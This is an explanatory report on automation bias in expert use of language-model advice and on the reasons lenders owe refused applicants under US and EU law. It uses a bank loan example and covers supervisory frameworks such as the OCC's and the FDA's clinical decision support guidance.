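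Professionals can also rely too little on a model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians with and without access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score among 50 physicians was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it. The physicians may have ignored good answers, or they may have prompted the model less effectively than the researchers did.

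### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues followed their think-aloud study with an experiment on 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight hard yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers wrote Theta's answers in advance with help from real models, and made half of them wrong. Participants weren't told how accurate Theta was. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to real sources, some with both and some with neither.

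| Shown with Theta's answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

When answers came without an explanation or sources, participants accepted wrong ones more often than correct ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the acceptance rates themselves. Explanations raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of correct answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.

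Confidence rose whatever the researchers added, even when Theta was wrong, so an officer's confidence after reading the model's reasons is weak evidence that the decision is right. The study compared a paragraph of explanation with none, so it doesn't show whether a longer paragraph would raise confidence further. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people favour longer, more detailed explanations, which suggests it might.

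Three of the 12 short explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally in only three questions, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

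Spitzer and colleagues tested a more expert group on a harder task, asking 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without a model. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or as step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

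The list was the most dangerous format when GPT-4 was wrong. Radiologists followed its wrong first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct, compared with about 30% for step-by-step reasoning. Length doesn't explain this, since the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step texts 189. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. A loan officer who reads four reasons for refusing an applicant might likewise stop looking for facts they leave out, such as the applicant's second job.

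A model can also display how uncertain its advice is. According to Kim and colleagues, earlier experiments found that some ways of doing this improved reliance and others didn't. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice available from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a rating for each case, which averaged the judgements of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, but the confidence interval was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

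In a bank, the model would make far fewer errors, so a larger share of such warnings would be false alarms. Suppose a red light appears on 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. If the model gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong, the officer sees 80 justified red lights and 90 false alarms. If it gets only 10 wrong, the officer sees 8 justified red lights and 99 false alarms, and would probably learn to ignore the light.

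### Persuasion or checking

Researchers disagree about how explanations affect readers. Sanchez and Yu warn that explanations can persuade by offering plausible rationalisations, and recommend testing them on experts who don't know which outputs are genuine. Spitzer and colleagues conclude from their experiment that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct a model's errors. If explanations mainly persuade, readers should accept more advice, both correct and wrong. If explanations help with checking, readers should accept wrong advice less often without rejecting correct advice more often.

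In Kim and colleagues' study, the explanations fit the first pattern and the sources fit the second. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked on a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because careful people clicked more. Still, a link lets the reader check the answer against something other than the model's own words.

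Spitzer and colleagues' results support their conclusion less firmly than it first appears. Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as with a near-bare diagnosis (25.0% to 30.6%). The reasoning seems to have helped them reject wrong diagnoses compared with the list, but not compared with hardly any explanation. With step-by-step reasoning they accepted more correct diagnoses, and GPT-4 was also right more often (80% of cases, against 75%). Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers controlled for whether the advice was correct, but it showed no significant effect when they kept only the cases in which every format was equally right or equally wrong. GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, so the figures for wrong advice come from very few patients.

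Other studies are similarly divided. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased output greatly reduced the benefit, and step-by-step reasoning didn't restore it. By contrast, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports that explanations of wrong predictions led some readers of radiology reports who had been wrong on their own to the right answer. Seeing why the AI was mistaken apparently made them reconsider.

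The two views are compatible if the effect depends on how easily a reader can test the explanation. A reader can check "The applicant pays €410 a month to another lender, see page 4 of the statements" in seconds, while "The applicant's overall financial profile suggests elevated risk" might persuade the reader but gives them nothing specific to check. The *JAMA* heat maps fit this explanation less neatly. They did reveal the models' mistakes, but a clinician who noticed that a model had looked at bone density still had to work out the correct diagnosis alone. Even with checkable reasons, an officer can confirm every debt the model cites and still miss an income that it left out.

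Persuasion can even raise average accuracy. If Kim and colleagues' participants had behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would have answered about 72% of questions correctly with explanations alone, 69% with sources alone and 63% with neither. Explanations lead to higher scores than sources here because they persuade people to accept a model that is usually right. Someone who accepted every answer would score 90%. A bank that judges its explanations by officers' average accuracy could therefore choose the ones that make officers least useful as a check on the model.

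### Time pressure

Checking a model's answer takes time, so people who are short of time should be easier to persuade. Kim and colleagues cite psychological studies in which superficial features of an explanation sway people more when time and knowledge are limited. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, similarly reports that people defer more to an automated answer as it becomes harder to verify. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they clicked on a source and 1.08 minutes when they didn't. They had no deadline, yet 189 of the 308 never clicked on a source.

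Time pressure also makes easy checks more valuable. An officer with eight minutes per application can't reread six months of bank statements, but can follow a link to one payment. An officer with two minutes may not open even that link, and a well-sourced explanation then has the same effect as any other persuasive text. Kim and colleagues suggest making sources more prominent or placing them above the explanation. The bank could go further and require the officer to open the cited page before accepting a refusal, though this would slow the queue.

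It is hard to tell from these trials how much time officers need, because Qazi and colleagues gave both groups the same 75 minutes and Spitzer and colleagues set no upper limit. The bank could find out by adding past applications with known errors in the model's recommendations to its officers' normal workload, while keeping the resulting decisions from reaching customers. If officers accepted 15 of 50 wrong recommendations, the acceptance rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 44%. The bank would also need to include correct recommendations, to measure how often officers rejected them. Repeating the test with twice as much time per file would show how many of the missed errors were due to haste.

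## The reasons owed to the person decided about

A loan officer reads the model's reasons before deciding and can still stop a mistake. The applicant gets reasons only after a refusal, often in a letter of a few lines, and can't see the lending policy or the model. Suppose the officer didn't notice that the applicant's payments of €410 a month to another lender had ended in March, and the bank refused a €15,000 loan. The applicant's next step depends largely on how much the letter reveals.

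### Understanding, contesting and changing a decision

An applicant who wants to understand why a loan was refused needs a short account of what counted most in the decision and whether a machine was involved. "Your existing debts were too high for a loan of this size" may be enough to explain what counted most.

An applicant who wants to contest the refusal needs the facts the bank relied on, in enough detail to show that one of them is wrong. If the bank cites "€410 a month to another lender", the applicant can reply with proof that the payments stopped. With less detail, an applicant who also has a credit card might not guess which debt the bank meant. The applicant may also need to know the rule the bank applied, because the rule itself could be unfair or unlawful.

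An applicant who wants a different answer next time needs a target, such as how much debt to pay off. Facts that support a complaint may not provide one. For example, an applicant can dispute a bankruptcy that the bank recorded by mistake, but can't undo a real one.

Detailed reasons matter especially to people with little credit history, whom lenders call "thin file" applicants. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes how a credit model can turn twelve months of account activity into measures such as average income, how much income fluctuates and how often the account is overdrawn. If the model mistook a transfer from the applicant's own savings for irregular income, the applicant could not discover the error from a letter that cited only "account activity".

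### Refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. Once a lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must also give specific reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation's two examples of insufficient reasons: that the applicant didn't meet the lender's internal standards, and that the applicant didn't reach a qualifying score.

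Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose the principal reasons, though listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. It must name a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness, but it needn't explain how or why the factor counted. For example, the letter can cite "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Regulation B therefore helps people contest a refusal more than it helps them understand or change one. An applicant can correct a wrong address history but doesn't learn how long to stay at an address before applying again.

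For scorecards, the CFPB allows lenders to choose reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose those people average 30 points for time in their job and lose 10 for missed payments. A refused applicant who gets 20 and loses 60 is 10 points behind on the first factor and 50 behind on the second, so the refusal letter lists missed payments first. A language model doesn't assign points to factors, so the lender has no point differences to rank.

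When a person decides, the reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that that person actually reviewed. When a lender combines scoring with human judgement, the reasons must come from the part the applicant failed, or from both parts if the score was borderline and a person then refused. The CFPB's comments don't mention generative models, and the bank's arrangement doesn't quite fit any of these categories. If the officer read the statements and refused because of the €410, the letter should probably give that reason. If the officer only clicked "accept", they have no independent reason to report, and the bank would have to find out what the model relied on.

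### The status of the CFPB's circulars

The CFPB once addressed complex algorithms in circulars from 2022 and 2023. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it told lenders that they couldn't rely on its sample checklist of reasons if the items didn't accurately identify why they had refused an applicant. The law firm BH Law PLLC summarises an example in which an AI system refuses someone because of their profession, and "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague a reason. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Latest CFPB Circular Regarding Artificial Intelligence and Credit Decisions* (2023) summarises the CFPB's stricter point, that lenders couldn't use "black box" algorithms that prevented them from accurately identifying their specific reasons.

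The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 in a Federal Register notice (2025). It explained that it would now issue guidance only when this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the notice covers 67 documents and doesn't question the content of any of them.

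The withdrawal removed the CFPB's guidance but left the regulation in place. In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, but National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* doesn't list the duty to give reasons among the core changes. A 2026 law-firm article on Mondaq also treats that duty as still applying to credit decisions made with AI. A bank that can't identify the real reasons for a refusal would therefore probably still break the rule, though the CFPB is less likely to act. According to the withdrawal notice, other federal regulators and the states share much of the CFPB's authority.

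The 2026 amendment also removed liability for practices that appear neutral but harm a protected group. An applicant who suspects that a model has this effect can no longer challenge it on that ground under Regulation B, so the reasons given for the individual decision matter more.

Two other laws give applicants access to data. If a lender refuses someone because of a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets them get a free copy and dispute its accuracy, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022*. This doesn't help if the model misread bank statements the applicant uploaded. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 goes further. It will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse them and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means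 for banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection. For the applicant with the €410 error, seeing the data could be more useful than a list of reasons.

### Refusals in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful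 information about the logic involved".

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22) is the leading judgment on that phrase. A mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

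Another Austrian court had ruled that the agency owed CK more information, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. The Vienna court then appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed at least her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The agency would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

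The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. She had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used, however complex the calculation was. If the refusal was based on a different rating from the one she received, the agency had to explain how it had reached the rating actually used.

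The agency had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

Trade secrets may matter less at the bank than they first seem to. The supplier holds the model's weights, but no applicant could use them as an explanation. The secret most useful to an applicant is probably in the bank's own lending policy, such as its limit on repayments as a share of income.

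The bank might object that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't apply when a loan officer decides. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated producing a score as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* explains. By analogy, a recommendation that officers nearly always accept could count as the decision, although SCHUFA supplied scores to other companies and the bank uses its model's recommendations itself. If so, records of how often officers overrule the model would also help show whether the bank owes applicants this explanation.

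Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, even if the decision wasn't fully automated. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of a system on the Act's high-risk list, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or triage emergency patients. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right.

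The starting date of the right in Article 86 is open to argument. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July, postponed the duties for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the chapter containing those duties, so on a literal reading the right already applies. However, the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed chapter. A bank could argue that the right has no effect until those rules apply, but a cautious bank would answer requests now.

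Borrowers may also be able to get an explanation and a review under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. These provisions apply whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the decision.

### One refusal under both regimes

Suppose the applicant earns €2,100 a month, the new loan would cost €300 a month, and the bank's policy limits total repayments to 30% of income. Total repayments would be €710, or about 34% of income, if the €410 monthly repayment is counted, and about 14% if it isn't.

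The bank could write:

*Your application did not meet our lending criteria.*

An explanation that cites only internal standards fails in the United States. It would also fail under the GDPR and Article 86 of the EU AI Act, because it reveals neither the data nor the main elements of the decision.

"Insufficient income" is more specific but still wrong, because the applicant's income was high enough without the debt. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) advises against a similar mistake. A bank had refused a mortgage because it couldn't establish that the applicant's income, though currently sufficient, would continue. The journal suggests "unable to determine continuation or stability of income" instead of "insufficient income".

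For the €15,000 loan, this reason would pass in the United States:

*Monthly payments of €410 to another lender.*

If a bank denied credit because of payments that had already stopped, giving those payments as the reason would still satisfy Regulation B. The regulation requires an accurate account of what the bank considered, and the bank did consider them. The applicant could then see the mistake and send proof that the payments had stopped.

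A European letter should contain more:

*An AI system read your payslips, bank statements and letter, and recommended refusal. It counted income of €2,100 a month and payments of €410 a month to another lender. With this loan, your repayments would take up 34% of your income. Our limit is 30%. Without the €410, the system would have recommended approval. A loan officer reviewed the recommendation and made the decision. You can correct any of these facts and ask for a new review.*

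This letter would probably pass under both regimes if it is true. The bank can easily check the income and the percentages, but it is much harder to know whether the model really counted the €410 and whether it would have recommended approval without it.

### When the model also writes the reasons

The model generates its reasons as text, so they can change from one run to the next. Suppose the bank runs the applicant's file ten times and the model recommends refusal in nine. The stated reason is the €410 in five of those nine, the gap in employment in three and irregular overtime in one. If the bank happens to use a run that mentions the gap, the applicant may spend the appeal explaining a period of unemployment that had little to do with the refusal.

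The bank has no simple way to decide which reason is the principal one. It could list all three, but if only the debt mattered, the other two would be inaccurate. It could choose the reason the model writes most often, but that may not be what led to the recommendation. Setting the temperature to zero would make the stated reason more consistent but not more accurate.

A fixed menu of reasons has a similar weakness. The bank could tell the model to choose from 20 approved phrases, which would prevent vague or rambling letters to applicants. But if clumsy grammar in an applicant's own letter lowered the chance of approval, the menu would have no phrase for it, and the model would choose a more respectable reason. The CFPB's withdrawn 2023 circular dealt with the same problem in the agency's own checklist.

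It would be safer for the officer to read the documents, decide, and record which fact settled the decision and where it appears. The letter could then give the officer's reason, using the model's text only as a draft. This works if the officer actually made the decision. An officer who accepts the recommendation first and then looks for a good reason in the file will produce a plausible letter that doesn't describe how the bank decided.

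The bank should also keep the original output and a record of the model version, instructions and settings. A new explanation generated when the applicant appeals may give a different reason, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then.

### An account of the model or of the decision

Lawyers read the Court of Justice's judgment differently. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025) concludes that companies must provide "detailed information on the data and formulas". That is hard to reconcile with the judgment, in which the Court considered a bare formula inadequate and cited guidelines that don't necessarily require companies to disclose the full algorithm. But the judgment requires more than Regulation B. It entitles people to an explanation of how the automated mechanism works as well as of its result, whereas an American lender needn't explain how a factor counted.

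CK's case supports both sides. The statement that certain data had "equal weighting" described the agency's general method and didn't help her understand her own result. Applicants can usually respond better to facts about their file than to a description of a model. But CK couldn't tell from the score she received that it didn't match the rating behind the refusal. Someone with access to the calculation had to check. People who want to challenge how a bank treats all employment gaps also need information beyond their own case.

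The wording of the two regimes suggests a way to reconcile these positions. Regulation B requires the factors "actually considered", and the Court of Justice requires the principles "actually applied". Both require the bank's account to be true, but neither obliges it to send applicants a description of the model's layers. The bank may therefore need to know a good deal about the model to write even a short, accurate explanation of a refusal. It can't simply copy out its lending policy, because the model may not have followed it.

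### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as "had your income been €2,370 a month, we would have approved the loan". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this approach in 2017 to help people understand, contest or change automated decisions without having to explain a model's internal workings. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave it some support in CK's case, suggesting that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The Court left that decision to the national court, so a counterfactual may not always satisfy the GDPR.

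One refusal can have several correct counterfactuals. Under the bank's 30% limit, the applicant would have qualified without the €410 debt, with an income of about €2,370, or with a loan of €11,000 on the same terms. Mentioning the debt lets the applicant see that the bank counted payments that had ended in March. The higher income is a goal for later, and the smaller loan is one the applicant could request today. If the bank mentions only income, the applicant may spend a year looking for a better-paid job when proof that the payments had ended would have been enough. The bank should therefore state the facts it relied on as well as the change it recommends.

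The three figures come from the bank's policy, so the bank also has to test whether the model's recommendations match it. It can do this without access to the model's weights, by editing the file and running the model on it again. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 36 of 40 runs on the original file and in 4 of 40 without the €410. The bank could then fairly write that the model would probably have recommended approval. If the model still recommended refusal in 28 of 40 runs, that sentence would be misleading, whatever the policy implied. When the bank deletes the payments, it should also adjust the account balances. Otherwise the bank statement won't add up, and the model may react to that instead.

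An applicant can also read a counterfactual about the past as a promise. Someone who reaches €2,370 six months later may face a new model, a stricter policy or higher interest rates. The bank could honour the figure for a fixed period if nothing else in the file got worse, or state clearly that the figure applies only to the original decision.

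## What supervisors and safety regulators ask for

Supervisors and safety regulators ask mainly for evidence that an institution controls how it uses a model. A bank supervisor, for example, has to judge the whole lending operation, not just the one refusal that an applicant challenges. If the model has started to count debts that ended months ago, the supervisor needs to know whether the bank would notice and whether it could find everyone it had wrongly refused. Supervisors and regulators also ask for some understanding of the model, but they often accept tests or tighter controls instead.

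### The American model-risk guidance

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the model risk guidance they had issued since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" from models, including decisions that rely on their output. Its main examples are financial loss, errors in financial statements and poor management decisions, so a wrongful refusal that costs the bank little would barely count as model risk, though other laws protect the applicant.

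The guidance divides validation, or checking whether a model performs as expected, into three parts. A review of conceptual soundness covers the model's design, assumptions and data. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened, for example by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

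The agencies are flexible even about conceptual soundness, the part that most involves understanding the model. For some models, they consider "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" more practical than evaluating the underlying theory. A bank could therefore support a complicated credit model partly by comparing its results with those of a simpler one.

None of this applied to the bank's language model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the guidance, excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies told banks to use their own risk management for such systems and planned to request information about them. For more than six months, a US bank had new federal guidance on validating its scorecard but none written for a language model that read the same applications.

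The April guidance isn't enforceable, which made the gap less important. A bank that ignores the guidance won't face supervisory criticism for that alone, though the agencies can still act if poor model management breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Its passage on suppliers would be hard to apply to a rented language model. The agencies accept that a supplier may withhold code, data or methods, but still consider it sound practice for a bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. The bank can measure performance itself by running the model on past applications. For the development data, it would have to rely on the supplier's description, if the supplier provided one.

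### The OCC's six pillars

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced the framework for examiners on 4 November, with sixteen components grouped under six pillars. An examiner might use these components to decide what evidence to look for when reviewing the bank's lending model.

| Pillar | The OCC's concern | Evidence the bank could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | A written limit: recommendations only, on personal loans under €20,000 |
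| Risk | What happens if its output is unfit for use | An estimate of the harm from wrongful refusals and bad loans |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | A loan officer's approval, and no access to the payment system |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | A named executive and monthly error reports |
| Resilience | How the bank detects failures, recovers and makes amends | A tested way to return to manual decisions |
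| Assurance | What shows that the controls keep working | Independent audits and tests with deliberate errors |

According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), under the Purpose pillar a bank may state a system's limits "in terms that can be tested", and examiners may treat activity outside those limits as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. For example, if a bank has approved and tested a model only for personal loans, and a loan officer gives it a small firm's accounts, the bank has lost control of how its staff use the model even if the recommendation is sensible.

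Resilience covers more than outages. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* points out that a system can cause harm while running normally in a technical sense. No outage alarm would go off if the bank's model answered every file within seconds but counted debts that had ended in all of them. Legal 500 reports that after such a failure, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess each person's harm and independently verify that it has put things right. The bank could do this only if it had kept each recommendation along with its documents and reasons.

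Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. Random samples often miss rare events. If an error affects one file in 2,000, a sample of 200 has only about a 10% chance of including it, and the bank would need to review about 6,000 files for a 95% chance. Checking every file automatically for that error would work better, for instance by matching each debt in the model's reasons to recent payments in the bank statements.

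The framework creates no new requirements. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks needn't assess themselves against it, and Mayer Brown notes that most of it describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) says examiners may still refer to it in upcoming examinations. An examiner couldn't fault the bank merely for departing from the framework, but might treat an untested fallback as a sign of unsafe practice under existing rules.

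### Tiers based on consequence and autonomy

The OCC framework's illustrative tiers run from Tier 4, where people control the system and it exposes no customer or financial data, to Tier 1, where the system has significant autonomy and can affect customers or their money. Steptoe lists seven factors for assigning a tier: the consequences of a decision, its reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance, which includes whether the bank built or bought the system. The OCC sets no mandatory formula for combining these factors and no fixed controls for each tier, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026).

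AI-assisted underwriting is in Tier 2 and real-time credit decisions are in Tier 1, so the bank's position depends heavily on its loan officer. Examiners distinguish human-in-the-loop control, in which a person approves an output before it takes effect, from human-on-the-loop control, in which the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Greenberg Traurig reports that a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or halt an action, and that high-volume approvals can undermine oversight.

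If the bank gives an officer 140 recommendations in a seven-hour day, the officer has three minutes for each, hardly enough to read six months of bank statements. The model would formally belong in Tier 2 but would effectively make most of the decisions. Planting errors in officers' normal workload and measuring how often they catch them would test their oversight better than checking their job description.

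A use can also become riskier without any change to the model. If the bank let the model approve loans under €1,000 automatically, it would gain authority that only the officer had before. Steptoe gives changes in authority and in access to customer information as reasons to reconsider a system's risk.

### What tracing an output involves

The OCC judges explainability by whether someone can trace an output to a rationale sufficient for legal obligations such as "adverse action notices", the refusal letters that Regulation B requires. As Legal 500 describes it, this criterion applies to individual outputs, so a bank could meet it without a general theory of how the model's layers work.

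Under the tiers, poor explainability is one factor that can raise a system's risk, and the bank can respond with tighter limits or more human review. But Regulation B requires the bank to give accurate reasons however good its other controls are. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC's position is that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, though opaque AI may make outcomes harder to explain.

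The word "trace" can also cover both a record of what happened and an account of why. A separate National Law Review article on the framework mentions records "sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions". For a refused loan, these could include the documents, instructions, model version, settings and output. They might show that the model found payments of €410 a month in the bank statements and cited them. They wouldn't establish that the payments led to the refusal, since the model might have recommended refusal because of a gap in employment. If the officer added no independent reason, the refusal letter needs that link between the payments and the refusal.

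Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, has urged banks and regulators to move from academic analysis towards decision-based techniques for explaining language models, according to Energy Risk's *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability*. The counterfactual test, in which the bank edits a file and reruns the model, would be one such technique.

### Canada's guideline and British doubts

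Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, defines a model more broadly. Its *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers AI methods as well as older statistical techniques, so it would apply to both a bank's language model and its scorecard.

When a bank justifies using an AI model, OSFI asks it to consider how much transparency and explainability the use requires, as well as alternative controls, especially for "black box" or autonomous models. In its response to consultation on *Guideline E-23*, OSFI says it added guidance on explainability for each stage of a model's life after institutions asked for more. But the guideline sets out principles, so a bank still has to decide how much transparency and explainability is enough for a €15,000 loan and defend its choice.

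OSFI also rates risk differently from the OCC. A Canadian bank's rating reflects inherent risk, meaning the risk before controls, and a model's complexity can count towards it. In the OCC's framework, classification may depend on consequences, autonomy and the degree of human oversight rather than technical sophistication. The Canadian approach may be safer where human review is weak, because a US bank that overestimates how well its officers review the model's output could put the model in too low a tier and then apply weaker controls everywhere else. Autonomy counts in Canada too, so the officer's role still matters there, but audits and error alarms wouldn't lower the rating.

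Some officials doubt that a human reviewer is much of a safeguard. Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important, according to Alexander's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026) in Risk.net. These were the executives' views, not new rules. Experiments on automation bias support their doubt about reviewers, but accountability doesn't catch errors by itself. It gives an executive a reason to pay for audits and stop a bad model. A bank that dropped human review would still need another way to protect applicants whose files the model misreads.

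### When medical software counts as a device

Understanding has a more formal role in American medical regulation. US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exemption in its January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
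2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

Under the independent-review condition, the FDA recommends giving clinicians a plain-language account of the software's purpose, inputs and method, the data behind it and its validation results. If a model suggests an antibiotic and cites the patient's test result and a passage from a treatment guideline, a doctor can check both. A doctor told only that the antibiotic is "87% likely to work" has nothing to review. A general description of how language models predict tokens wouldn't help much either, because it would be the same for every patient.

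Software can explain its output well and still not qualify for the exemption. A program that reads chest X-rays fails the condition on images, and one that advises patients directly fails the condition that it support a health professional. The FDA is also unlikely to accept that time-critical software meets the independent-review condition, because a doctor in an emergency may not have time to review the explanation. For this reason, a model that ranked patients in an emergency queue would probably count as a device.

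Software that fails a condition is regulated as a device rather than banned, and its maker may have to give the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, and many use neural networks whose calculations no doctor could follow. In effect, software can avoid some regulatory review if clinicians can check its recommendations, and an opaque model can be authorised on evidence that it performs well.

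This arrangement depends on clinicians using the information they receive. The FDA asks whether software enables independent review, but people in the reliance experiments often failed to catch wrong advice. Software could therefore meet the FDA's condition even if clinicians accept nearly everything it recommends.

Under the January guidance, the FDA also doesn't intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It previously expected exempt software to offer a list of options. The change may be less risky than it sounds, because lists misled radiologists more than step-by-step reasoning did in a study by Spitzer and colleagues. However, the study's cases included scans, which exempt software can't analyse, so the result may not apply to such software.

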